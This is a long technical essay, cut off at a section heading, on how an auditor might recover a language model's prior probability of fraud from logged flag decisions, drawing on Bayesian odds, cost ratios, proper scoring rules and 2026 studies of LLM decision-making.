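Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, and when the signals are recorded, this random variation could in principle reveal more, depending on where it comes from. Economists often assume that the log odds of choosing one action over another are proportional to its advantage in expected utility. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, fit a model of this kind to medical diagnoses by language models. Rescaling the costs to offset a different prior preserves which action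 is better after each signal but changes the size of its advantage, because the divisor that dropped out of the proof differs between the two priors. The advantage of flagging is close to the full cost of a missed fraud when the evidence of fraud is overwhelming, and the advantage of passing is close to the full cost of a false alarm when the evidence of honesty is overwhelming. For the model with a prior of 50%, a missed fraud costs less than a false alarm, so under the economists' assumption it would let through clear frauds more often than it would flag clearly honest payments. The model with a prior of 5% would make the opposite error more often.

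The variation could instead come from how the model reads the evidence, so that the log odds of flagging depend on the ratio of its posterior odds to its threshold. In all three rows of the table, that ratio is the document's likelihood ratio divided by 4, so the three models would have identical error rates. An auditor who infers a prior from error rates is therefore relying on an assumption about the noise.

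### How far apart the posteriors stay

In the table, a prior of 20% has odds 4.75 times those of a prior of 5%. After a document with a ratio of 8 the posterior odds are 2 and 8/19, and the first is again 4.75 times the second. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, derive the general relation for two Bayesians, *A* and *B*, who have different priors but agree about how probable each signal is in each state. Writing Bayes' rule in odds form for both and dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

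$$\frac{\text{posterior odds of }B}{\text{posterior odds of }A}=\frac{\text{prior odds of }B}{\text{prior odds of }A}$$

The error factor depends only on the assumed and true priors, so it is the same after every signal. If the auditor assumes a prior of 5% and the true prior is 20%, every posterior the auditor calculates will have odds that are too low by a factor of 4.75, no matter how many entries are logged. The auditor can still calculate the change in odds correctly. A document with a known likelihood ratio of 8 multiplied the model's odds of fraud by 8, whatever they were.

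The gap in *probability* does vary with the evidence. Priors of 5% and 20% are 15 percentage points apart. A likelihood ratio of 8 widens the gap to 37 points, while a ratio of 200 instead narrows it to 7 points, with posteriors of 91% and 98%. Kartik and colleagues show that whenever two priors differ, some signal widens the gap, but no signal can reverse the order of the two beliefs or move them in opposite directions.

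They also prove that both parties expect information to narrow the gap between their beliefs. Suppose a search finds a police bulletin for 80% of fraudulent payments and 10% of honest ones. Finding a bulletin then has a likelihood ratio of 8, and finding none has a ratio of 2/9. An auditor with a prior of 20% expects the search to find a bulletin 24% of the time. A model with a prior of 5% would move to 30% with a bulletin and 1.2% without one, so the auditor expects the model's posterior to average 8%. The expected gap falls from 15 points to 12, but the gap grows to 37 points when the search finds a bulletin. Those cases are also the most likely to end in a flag and a complaint, so an auditor who looks only at disputed flags may be looking at the decisions where a wrong guess about the prior causes the largest errors.

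Very strong evidence makes the prior matter less. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, a prior of 5% gives a posterior of 99.8% and a prior of 50% gives 99.99%, a difference that would change the conclusions of few audits. But a prior of one in a million gives only 1%, so the auditor still needs some reason from outside the log to exclude a prior that low.

### What the auditor knows about payoffs and likelihoods

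How much an auditor can learn about the prior from a log depends on which of the other quantities they already know. They can learn the most when they know both the payoffs and the likelihoods, because every decision then sets an upper or lower limit on the prior. If the two errors are equally bad, a flag at a likelihood ratio of 5 means that the prior odds are at least 1/5, and a pass at a ratio of 3 means that they are at most 1/3. The prior is therefore between 17% and 25%. A pass at 3.9 and a flag at 4.1 would narrow the range to between 19.6% and 20.4%.

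This works only if the strength of the evidence varies across the log. If every payment came with evidence of ratio 20 or more and the model flagged them all, the auditor could learn from ten thousand entries only that the model's prior was above 4.8%. The calculation also assumes that the same prior lies behind every entry. If the bank rewrote its system prompt halfway through the year, the auditor would need to analyze the two halves separately.

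If the auditor knows the likelihoods but not the payoffs, the same varied log determines the switch point, while the prior could still be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Yamin and colleagues had the reverse problem. They needed to know a language model's beliefs to infer how it weighs a missed diagnosis against a false one, so they asked the model for a probability in a separate query and used the answer as a stand-in for its belief.

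Their loss function also covers a third action, deferring the decision, which has the same loss whether or not the patient is ill. Such an action doesn't give an auditor a fixed unit for measuring the other losses, because it adds a second equation but also another unknown loss. Requiring human review to have the same loss in both states would exclude the particular rivals in the last section's rescaled examples, where those losses differed, but other rivals would remain. For example, a model with a prior of 20%, a loss of 1 for either error and a loss of 0.2 for review passes payments with a likelihood ratio below 1, sends those between 1 and 16 to review, and flags the rest. A model with a prior of 50% and losses of 0.4 for a missed fraud, 3.4 for a false alarm and 0.2 for review has the same two switch points.

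The likelihoods are usually unknown too, because the log records the bulletin's text but not how strongly the model updates on it. A model with a prior of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 38 for the bulletin reaches a posterior of 67%, as does a model with a prior of 20% and a ratio of 8, or a prior of 50% and a ratio of 2. If the auditor knows that the model treats the two errors as equally bad, they can infer from a flag that the posterior was above 50%, but not how much the bulletin contributed to it.

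Probability theory partly limits these combinations. A Bayesian cannot treat every possible text as evidence of fraud, because the probabilities of all the texts it might receive must add up to 1 in each state. But this limit depends on the probabilities the model assigns to texts it never received, which the log does not record.

The auditor also cannot assume that a given fact has a fixed strength as evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*) gave models arithmetic problems with a wrong proposed answer. All nine models in this part of the study adopted the wrong answer more often when it was labelled as tool output than when a user supplied it. Within the user's message, models adopted the answer more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", and the median difference in adoption rate was 0.176. Anyone writing the message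 can choose the more persuasive wording, so the added strength depends on the claimed source rather than the actual one.

The order of the documents matters too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), a study of question answering with retrieved documents, finds that models are less likely to abandon their initial answer when the evidence confirming it comes first. It also finds that models that start with one supporting and one opposing document then need more evidence to change their answer than models that start with none. For a Bayesian, two equally strong documents on opposite sides would cancel out, so changing the answer would take as much further evidence as before.

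Asking the model how strong the evidence is does not easily fill this gap. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which uses language models to forecast events, tried asking for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio directly. The answers were inflated and often had the wrong sign, meaning the model treated evidence for an event as evidence against it. The paper got better results by asking the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the observation would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical it would be if the event were not. It then added 0.5 to both scores and took the logarithm of their ratio. With this method, scores of 9 and 1 give a likelihood ratio of about 6, and the ratio cannot exceed 21. The paper describes the scores as surrogates for likelihoods. *BASIL* similarly uses two separate questions, asking for the probability of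 the evidence under the outcome and under its opposite.

A model's assessment of a text may also have little influence on whether it follows that text. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values had to satisfy a list of conditions. The models often correctly rejected a proposed solution that broke a condition when asked to check it, but they adopted between 93% and 100% of these rejected solutions when given them while solving the puzzle. So an auditor who asks the bank's model whether the bulletin is reliable may get a sound assessment that had no influence on the flag.

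### A prompt without documents is also a signal

An auditor with access to the model might try to measure its prior by removing the bulletin, running the rest of the prompt again and seeing what happens. Whatever the model believes then is what it believes given the remaining text. If *w* is the wording of the prompt and *d* is the document, then

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times LR(w)\times LR(d\mid w)$$

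where *LR* is the likelihood ratio of each. Removing the document removes only the last factor. The first two remain multiplied together, and the auditor has measured the probability of fraud after reading the instructions.

That number is the right starting point for judging what the bulletin added under those instructions. But it isn't the prior from pretraining, and the difference may be large. In the earlier example with invented figures, the words "You are a fraud analyst" raised the probability of fraud from 5% to 25%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 6, not much less than the bulletin's.

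Removing a document may also give the model evidence. If the bank's system normally runs a search before each decision, a prompt with no bulletin looks like a search that found nothing. With the search rates used above, an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 2/9 and lowers a prior of 5% to 1.2%. The auditor would then underestimate the model's initial suspicion.

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found another way a sparse prompt affects the answer. The last step of a language model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a score for each token in its vocabulary. In every family of models they examined, one direction in the space of these states encodes how common each token was in the training text. The state's component along this direction works as an exponent on the token frequencies, which have their full effect on the prediction when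 it is 1 and none when it is 0.

The experimenters tested prompts of the form "[context], we can find the ...", changing only the opening. The exponent was small after "In the Louvre" and grew as the opening became vaguer, up to "In this world". On 200 passages from Wikipedia, the exponent fell as the model read further into a coherent passage but stayed high when they shuffled the words. When they spliced in a second article partway through, the exponent jumped at the join and then fell again. The model's reliance on frequency was determined by how much information the text contained, not by its length.

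The prior in this experiment is over the next token, not over a state of the world, and the auditor can observe the model's belief about fraud only through tokens. If "pass" is more common than "flag" in the training text, removing the documents could make the model more likely to output "pass" for a reason unrelated to how often payments are fraudulent. The language of the prompt can also matter. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tests models on equivalent questions in different languages, without documents, to find cases where the same model answers correctly in one language but wrongly or not at all in another. A bank that operates in several countries could get different baselines from the same model.

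### Experiments with the same evidence and different training

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question about France that follows the sentence "The capital of France is London". Experiments on such conflicts show that models can answer identical text differently depending on what they learned in training, as the proof leads one to expect.

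One way to show this is to change the training and keep the text the same. *Search From the Start* (2026) compares a model whose pretraining included searching with conventional models that used the same amount of computation. The experimenters fixed the search queries so that no model could gain by asking better ones, and supplied passages that either supported the true answer or had been edited to support a false one. The model pretrained with search appeared to rely more on the passages. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses 25 models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 synthetic documents written as if a particular false fact were true. When challenged in conversation, these models held on to the false fact better than a model that received such facts through its prompt, even though the experimenters had trained that model to accept them.

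A document in the prompt may also have no effect on the model's decision, even when the model can retrieve its contents. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests phrases that have a literal and a figurative meaning, in long texts where a distant clue determines which one applies. DeepSeek V4 Pro could retrieve the clue 98.9% of the time. In the 175 cases where the clue went against the model's default reading, it switched to the correct reading only 80.6% of the time, while other models reached 100% on the same kind of test. An auditor who saw the clue in the log and confirmed that the model could repeat it would still not know whether the clue had affected the model's interpretation.

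*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that conflict within the training data predicts a model's resistance to persuasion better than how often the model has seen a fact. The researchers measured this conflict by how much the meaning of the model's answers varied when it had no context. The result is hard to reconcile with a simple Bayesian picture, in which a model whose probability is split between two answers should shift most when new evidence arrives. Because a model may be uncertain and still resist new evidence, an auditor can't infer a strong prior from resistance alone.

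Kawada and Kellis examined the role of the prior more closely by measuring how probable each answer was under a model before showing it to the model. They compared the wrong answer a model gave most often when working alone with other wrong answers that were equally far from the truth. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and the matched alternatives 6% of the time. The source and the size of the error were the same, so the answers differed in how probable they were under the model beforehand.

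They then measured how much of this initial preference survived. For a Bayesian, a difference of 1 in prior log odds produces a difference of 1 in posterior log odds, which is the constant factor again. In the nine models tested on arithmetic, the prior's weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. If weights like these applied to the bank's model, priors of 5% and 20%, which differ in odds by a factor of 4.75, would lead to posteriors that differ by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8. (The slopes below 1 that Imran and colleagues found show a discount on the evidence, which is a separate departure from Bayes' rule.)

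A constant discount doesn't help the auditor infer the prior, because the proof still holds when we raise *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) to the power of the weight. But the weight was lower for answers from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than for answers from a user (0.30 to 0.85). One set of rescaled utilities can't compensate for two different weights, so in principle an auditor who knew both weights could work out the prior by comparing the switch points for the two kinds of source. But a tool's answers also get a boost that doesn't depend on the prior, and the comparison would mix up the two effects.

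In all these models, the prior came from training data that the experimenters did not control. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, wrote all the training data themselves. They trained small language models, most with about 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million text games. In each game, a locked chest or similar obstacle blocks the way out, and the player has a familiar tool, such as a key, and an alternative, such as a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but if the lock has changed, the key never works and the hammer does. A single failure of the key is therefore five times as likely with a changed lock as with a normal one.

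A scripted Bayesian player produced the training games, switching to the hammer with a probability equal to its posterior that the lock had changed. Some obstacles had changed in 5% of games and others in 30%, and after one failure Bayes' rule gives posteriors of 21% and 68%. The trained models gave switching a probability of 22% for the first kind of obstacle and 67% for the second. Each model saw the same evidence for both kinds, so only their frequencies in the training games differed. The odds of switching differ by a factor of about 7.2, close to the factor of 8.1 between the prior odds.

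OLMo-3-7B, a larger open model with 7 billion parameters and ordinary pretraining, showed the same tendency. The experimenters described the games to it in natural language and told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time when its prior for the familiar tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. Here the experimenters had to estimate the prior's strength from the model, and nobody can check the figures against a correct posterior.

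An auditor given records from the small models could work backwards to their priors, because these models choose each action about as often as they believe it to be right. After reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to a reward, they no longer did. For obstacles that change 5% of the time, the probability of switching after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, when trying the key again is still better. After two failures, when switching is better, it rose from 56% to 77%. An auditor who treated the new probabilities as beliefs and divided out the known likelihood ratios would infer a prior of 2% from the choices after one failure and 12% from those after two, for the same model and the same obstacles.

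Reinforcement learning could also fail to teach a model an action. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made early switching rare in some sets of training games. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs with the standard amount of training learned to switch, and switching became rarer during training. The evidence in those games still favoured the hammer. If the bank's model has almost never seen anyone send a payment to human review, its failure to send one may not indicate the probability it assigns to fraud.

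## Fixing the model's payoffs

An auditor who knew how the bank's model weighs a false alarm against a missed fraud could tell which row of the last section's table describes it. Rearranging the formula for the switch point *L*\* gives the prior odds in terms of the cost ratio *c*:

$$\text{prior odds}=\frac{c}{L^{*}}$$

If the switch point is 4 and the two errors are equally bad, *c* is 1, the prior odds are 1/4 and the prior is 20%. Economists usually recover beliefs the same way, by assuming a utility function, or arranging payments meant to impose one, and then working back from the choices.

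If the model actually weights a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed fraud, *c* is 2, the prior odds are 1/2 and the prior is one third. Any error in the cost ratio changes the prior odds, and the odds of every posterior, by the same factor. An auditor who knows *c* only to within a factor of 1.5 can place the prior between 14% and 27%.

Some questions can be answered with a rougher estimate of *c*. After a document with a likelihood ratio of 8, the model's posterior odds are 2*c*, so it thought fraud more likely than not if *c* is above 1/2. To answer the customer's complaint, the auditor only needs to know whether the model treats a missed fraud as less than twice as bad as a false alarm. This is still uncertain if the model was instructed to catch thieves.

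### Assuming that the model has no stakes

The simplest way to fix the payoffs is to assume they are the same in every state. Tsakas says a person has *no stakes* in a set of states if the usual methods of rewarding honest reports would reveal her actual beliefs about them. This is the same as assuming state-independent utility, which choices between acts can't test.

The assumption can lead to large errors about beliefs. In Tsakas's insurance example, suppose the wife gives her husband only a 10% chance of recovery, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her choices would then suggest that she gives him a 90% chance. If his employer will extend his contract only when recovery is more than 80% likely, and is guided by what she seems to believe, the employer will extend it even though she thinks recovery is unlikely.

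A language model loses no money when a thief uses a stolen card, but training can still make it act as though one of the two kinds of error were much worse than the other. The auditor needs to know how the model's choices respond to each kind. In the medical study described earlier, Yamin and colleagues found that some models almost always deferred when asked for a diagnosis, even though the prompt gave no cost for being wrong. The fitted cost of deferring was close to zero relative to the cost of a false positive.

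### Writing the costs in the prompt

An auditor who can run the model can write prompts that state the loss from each mistake. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) builds such prompts from 20 public datasets. In one, a student has failed all nine courses of the first two semesters, and the model must decide whether to intervene with academic support. The loss is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to intervene before the student drops out. Intervening has the lower expected loss when the probability of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The paper presents the same trade-off in eight ways, including as an insurance policy, a bet and a bare ratio of losses, without stating the threshold in the prompt.

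The bank's auditor could state that both errors cost 100 euros, rerun the logged payments and look for the new switch point. This gives the prior only if the model adopts the stated costs and reading them doesn't change its belief.

Yamin and colleagues tested adoption on four clinical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. They looked for the losses from a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that made the models' decisions most probable, given the probabilities the models had stated separately. The overall scale of these losses is arbitrary, so only their ratios are meaningful.

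When the prompt prescribed a set of costs, the fitted ratios usually moved towards the prescribed ones, though some stopped partway and others overshot. A minority moved in the wrong direction, in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high effort and 25% at minimal effort. The ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs, which the bank's auditor needs, moved the wrong way more often than the ratio for deferral.

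If a model only partly adopts the prescribed payoffs, an auditor who assumes full adoption will infer the wrong prior. Suppose the bank's model by default treats a false alarm as four times as bad as a missed fraud, and the prompt prescribes equal costs. If the model moves halfway on a logarithmic scale, it treats false alarms as twice as bad. An auditor who observes a switch point of 4 and assumes full adoption will then infer a prior of 20% when the true prior is one third. Yamin and colleagues count a move of 80% to 120% of the distance as approximately on target. At the lower end of that range, the model would still have a cost ratio of about 1.3, and the true prior would be 25%.

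The auditor can't find out whether the model has adopted the costs it was given by asking which costs it uses. Yamin and colleagues asked a model this, then compared its decisions with those implied by its stated costs and probabilities.

| Model | Decisions that match the costs it described for the task | Decisions that match the costs fitted to its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24% | 82% |
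| GPT-5, high effort | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The right-hand column has an advantage because the researchers chose its payoffs to fit the same decisions. Even so, a 24% match is worse than random guessing among three actions. Compared with the payoffs that fitted their decisions, the models often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false diagnosis. Describing a particular patient before asking about payoffs slightly improved two models' descriptions and made DeepSeek-R1's worse.

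These fitted costs assume that the model acted on the probabilities it stated. When the researchers added random noise that moved those probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Random errors tend to cancel in such a fit, but consistent errors remain, so if a model stated odds twice as high as those it acted on, the fitted cost ratio would be off by a factor of about two.

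Still, the results support the idea that costs and beliefs are separate influences on a model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each prescription would reduce a model's losses if it fully adopted the prescribed costs and kept its beliefs. These predictions correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs the model seemed to have adopted. Most of the prediction error therefore arose because the model did not fully adopt the prescribed costs.

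### When money is not utility

Stating the costs in euros also assumes that the model values every euro equally. Suppose the auditor offers the bank's model a choice between 90 euros if the payment is fraudulent and 10 euros if it is honest. A model that maximises expected money takes the first option when its probability of fraud is above 10%. If the model instead acts as though the value of a sum were its square root, the first prize is worth three times as much as the second, and the model takes the first option only above 25%. An auditor who assumed that the model maximised expected money, and found it indifferent between the options, would infer a 10% probability of fraud when the model's probability was 25%.

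Language models seem averse to risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as a 5% return with a 10% deviation or a 12% return with a 20% deviation. All twelve gave up some return to avoid risk, though the amount differed among developers. Because the prompt stated the risks, the researchers could measure the models' preferences without knowing their beliefs about investments.

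An auditor could measure the bank's model in the same way and correct for its risk aversion. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* makes such a correction for human subjects by estimating their risk attitudes and probabilities together and using the former to adjust the latter. But a correction measured on one set of prompts may not suit another. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different place in the menu could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change the strength of the model's preference between them. The order of preference was fairly stable, so these shifts mattered mostly near indifference, which is where an auditor looks for a switch point.

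They also fine-tuned an open model to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then matched the target closely. A bank could therefore give a model known preferences before deploying it, though this wouldn't help with decisions an earlier model had already made.

### When stated costs change the belief

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether stating payoffs changes a model's belief. They first asked for a probability five times without mentioning payoffs, and averaged the answers. They then gave the same evidence with payoffs stated, and asked for a probability and an action together. The six models were small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

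Changing the payoffs shifted the models' stated probabilities, although the evidence was identical and the payoffs should have made no difference. After allowing for random variation between answers, the shifts were roughly 16 to 24 percentage points when the models answered directly. They were 10 to 27 points when the models were asked to reason first or shown a worked example. Between a quarter and a half of the direct answers also chose the action with the higher expected loss, given the probability in the same answer.

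If reading the costs moved the bank's model from 20% to 40%, its odds would rise by a factor of 2.7. The auditor would then have measured a belief that the measurement had changed, and the error would be larger than the factor of 2 that comes from treating a cost ratio of 2 as 1. Larger models may do better. The researchers describe earlier tests as finding frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent.

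They then trained the small models to keep the two steps separate. The target answer for each training prompt contained the probability the model had given earlier and the action with the lowest expected loss under that probability. The targets didn't depend on actual outcomes, so the training taught consistency rather than better forecasting. Some models learned to give a short answer, and others learned to write out reasoning that used the probability in the calculation.

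With short answers, training reduced the shift in probability to between 2 and 12 points. With reasoning, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases, as long as the prompt used a familiar presentation. They did worse when the training data lacked a whole class of presentations. In those cases, models giving short answers still made 16% to 43% of their decisions against their own stated probabilities, and three of the models trained to reason did worse than they had before training with ordinary reasoning prompts. New subject areas had little effect on how well the models applied the costs but doubled or tripled the shift in probability. A bank using this training would need to include payment data and the forms in which its own prompts state costs.

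A prompt may also omit the costs. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of their prompts and substituted an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one stating that the intervention would take 45 minutes. The models had to identify which cost was missing and decline to act. Without training, direct answers correctly identified what was present or missing in only 11% to 43% of cases. After training for short answers, five of the six models did so in at least 93%. This training made the models worse at making decisions when the costs were present, so the researchers used one trained model to check the prompt and another to decide. Together, the two handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly for five of the six models.

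This arrangement would improve a bank's future logs, because if a prompt left out the costs, the model would point that out instead of issuing a flag based on an unknown cost. It is less useful for decisions already in the log. The trained model has learned to act on the probability that the original model stated, so its decisions can't show whether the original acted on that probability too.

### Measuring the costs with a supplied probability

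Another approach is to try to measure the model's costs without changing them. The auditor could tell the bank's model that investigators put the probability of fraud at some figure, and raise that figure until the model flags the payment. If it starts to flag at 67%, or odds of 2 to 1, its cost ratio is 2. Dividing this ratio by the logged switch point of 4 gives prior odds of 1/2.

This resembles the method with imaginary lotteries that would recover the beliefs of the downhearted Mr Smith. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) likewise requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability. The later *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* notes that this system may not yield a unique belief, because the hypothetical probability is chosen arbitrarily.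 A related system by Karni and Schmeidler (1981) guarantees a unique belief.

Consistency requires a language model's cost ratio to be the same whether or not the prompt contains a probability. But Yamin and colleagues found that models deferred less often when the prompt included the true probability of illness, as if deferral had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. The same thing happened when they added the probability that the model itself had given in a separate context, which should not have been new information to it.

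The researchers also predicted how much the true probabilities would reduce each model's losses if its costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual reductions (−0.26), but the correlation was 0.75 once the researchers allowed the costs to change as well. So a cost ratio that an auditor measures with a probability in the prompt may differ from the one behind the logged decisions, which were made without one. The models' decisions were also more regular when the prompt included a probability, with 90% to 99% matching the newly fitted costs. An auditor could easily mistake that regularity for evidence that the measurement was sound.

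### Proper scoring rules

A decision to flag shows only that the model's probability is above some threshold. Under the scoring rules mentioned earlier, the model reports the probability itself. A rule is *proper* if an honest report gets the highest score on average.

The quadratic rule is a common example. A person reports a probability *r* that a payment is fraudulent. She receives 100 euros minus a penalty of 100(1 − *r*)² if it is fraudulent, or minus 100*r*² if it is honest. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected penalty, in units of 100 euros, is

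$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The second term on the right doesn't depend on her report. The first is never negative and is zero only when *r* equals *p*, so any other report raises her expected penalty. If she believes the probability of fraud is 20%, she expects a penalty of 16 euros if she reports 20% and 25 euros if she reports 50%.

The proof assumes that a euro is worth the same to her in both states. If it is worth γ₁ when the payment is fraudulent and γ₂ when it is honest, the report with the highest expected utility satisfies

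$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\gamma_1}{\gamma_2}$$

If her belief in fraud is 20% and euros are worth four times as much to her in case of fraud, she would report 50%. Changing the rule would not fix this because, by the rescaling proof, two people with different beliefs can have the same preferences between acts. Tsakas points out that no rule can then lead both of them to prefer reporting their own true belief to reporting the other's.

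Risk aversion can also distort reports, even when utility doesn't depend on the state. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, notes that economists understand proper scoring rules as a way to get probabilities from people who are rational and risk-neutral. The paper constructs a rule that limits the size of misreports if risk aversion is below a known bound. Another solution is to reward people with chances of winning a fixed prize. Someone who maximises expected utility values a 40% chance of the prize exactly twice as much as a 20% chance, however risk-averse they are about money. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, by Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), evaluated this method for eliciting beliefs, after it had worked well in an earlier experiment on risks with known probabilities. The method removes the effect of risk aversion, but the prize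 can still be worth more in one state than in another.

All of these rules need a payment that the person cares about. An auditor can describe the quadratic rule in a prompt, but the model will receive nothing. At best, it will follow the description and answer as an honest forecaster would, but it might have done so after a plain request too. The extra text may also do harm. When Yamin and colleagues included the costs of wrong diagnoses in a request for a probability, the answers typically differed from those to the plain request by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model. Repeating the plain request gave differences of 0.09 to 0.11. Those costs were not a scoring rule, so the result suggests only that mentioning payoffs can change a stated probability.

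### Very large stakes

Two papers propose using very large sums to overwhelm the differences between states: *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) and *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999). The second deals with a person who already stands to gain or lose in ways the observer can't see, such as someone who has privately insured herself against an event.

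If a person's utility has upper and lower limits, then beyond a certain point more money adds almost nothing to it and further losses take almost nothing away. When the stakes are high enough, winning brings her close to the upper limit and losing brings her close to the lower one, whatever she started with.

Suppose the woman's utility for total wealth *w*, measured in euros, is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*/100)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. She believes that an event has a 20% probability. She will have nothing if it happens and 300 euros if it doesn't, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer offers her a bet that wins 100 euros if the event happens and loses 100 if it doesn't, then finds the stated chance of winning at which she likes a lottery with the same prizes as much as the bet. Winning rather than losing changes her utility much more when she starts with nothing than when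 she starts with 300 euros, so the matching chance is 53%. At stakes of 1,000 euros, the difference in starting wealth hardly matters, and the matching chance is 20%, her true belief.

The example works because the curve has the same limits in both states. Bounded utility alone isn't enough, since the rescaled utilities in the proof would be bounded too. If the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes were twice as large in one state, the odds inferred at very high stakes would still be wrong by a factor of 2.

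Tsakas objects that the method recovers the belief only in the limit as the stakes grow, so it needs many choices and payments that are either enormous or hypothetical. Jaffray and Karni's second procedure first infers the hidden gains and losses, then elicits the probability in a standard way. It suits someone with a secret insurance policy better than Mr Smith, who cares about his wife for reasons that no payment could represent.

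An auditor can type enormous stakes into a language model's prompt, but these are hypothetical, and it is unclear what they would accomplish. The method requires the model's responses to stated sums to level off at the same limits for fraudulent and honest payments, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training on text to guarantee this. The small models' beliefs also shifted at cost ratios no greater than 10, so mentioning a billion euros in a prompt might change the model's belief as well as its decision.

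### The training loss as the utility

Training penalises a model's outputs, and whoever trains the model knows the penalty exactly. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) treated that penalty as the utility. They studied CheXNeXt, a neural network that scores chest X-rays between 0 and 1 for the presence of disease. Its training data had 112,120 images, about 1.3% of them labelled for pneumonia.

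Developers often weight the penalty so that a network pays more attention to a rare disease. If errors on images with pneumonia have weight β and errors on the others have weight 1 − β, the score with the lowest expected penalty satisfies

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\times\frac{\text{belief}}{1-\text{belief}}$$

With equal weights, the best score equals the belief, so the unweighted penalty is a proper scoring rule. Setting β to 0.99, close to the value in an earlier version of the network, multiplies the odds by 99. An image with a 1.3% probability of pneumonia should therefore get a score of 57%.

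Caplin and colleagues trained networks with several weights and compared their scores with how often pneumonia was present. The scores followed the formula closely, so anyone who knew β could divide the odds of the score by β/(1 − β) and recover a probability that matched the observed frequency. The bank's auditor would like to do the same calculation. However, the researchers averaged the predictions over 400 training runs for each weight, and they note that other studies have found single networks of this type to be overconfident.

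Applying the method to a language model is harder. The pretraining penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. If the auditor used it as the utility behind the bank's decisions, they would infer the probability that the word "flag" comes next in a text, not the probability of fraud. Later training rewards whole answers, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the relative cost of false alarms and missed frauds. In the locked-chest games described earlier, reinforcement learning broke the match between the small models' beliefs and how often they chose each action.

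An auditor who can retrain a model might also hope to change the penalty and watch how the decisions respond while the beliefs stay fixed. Caplin and colleagues tested whether a network learns the same things from the same images under different penalties. They took networks trained with one weight, converted their scores to the best ones for another weight, and compared their losses with those of networks trained with that second weight. If training found the best of everything the network could learn, no network should do better under a given penalty than the one trained with it.

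Networks trained with β at 0.99 had an average loss of 0.01370 under their own penalty. Networks trained with β at 0.7 had a loss of 0.01365 under the 0.99 penalty, after conversion. The gap is less than half a percent, but networks trained with lower weights did better throughout, and the researchers could reject the simple account (*p* = 0.001). The results fitted a different account, in which a network acts as though some ways of learning reduced its payoff, and the penalty determines which of them are still worthwhile.

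The penalty therefore affected what the networks could tell from an image as well as how they reported it. Changing the payoffs in training can thus change the likelihood ratios too. In the fraud example, if the auditor retrained a copy of the bank's model with a heavier penalty for false alarms, and the copy flagged fewer payments, part of the difference could come from the copy giving the police bulletin a different weight as evidence.

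## Asking the model for its probability and checking the answer

An auditor who can still run the bank's model could ask it how probable fraud is. The answer, an *elicited belief*, provides a probability that the log lacks. If the answer is 30% after the model reads a document with a likelihood ratio of 8, the posterior odds are 3 to 7, and dividing them by 8 gives a prior of about 5%. The auditor can calculate this without knowing how the model weighs a false alarm against a missed fraud.

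The calculation works only if the model used the number it stated to make its decision. A model may have learned from its training text what figures people usually give when asked such questions, and decided on "flag" in some other way. If it acted as though fraud had a probability of 67%, the prior behind the flag was 20%, even though the model stated 30%.

### Two tests that assume nothing about payoffs

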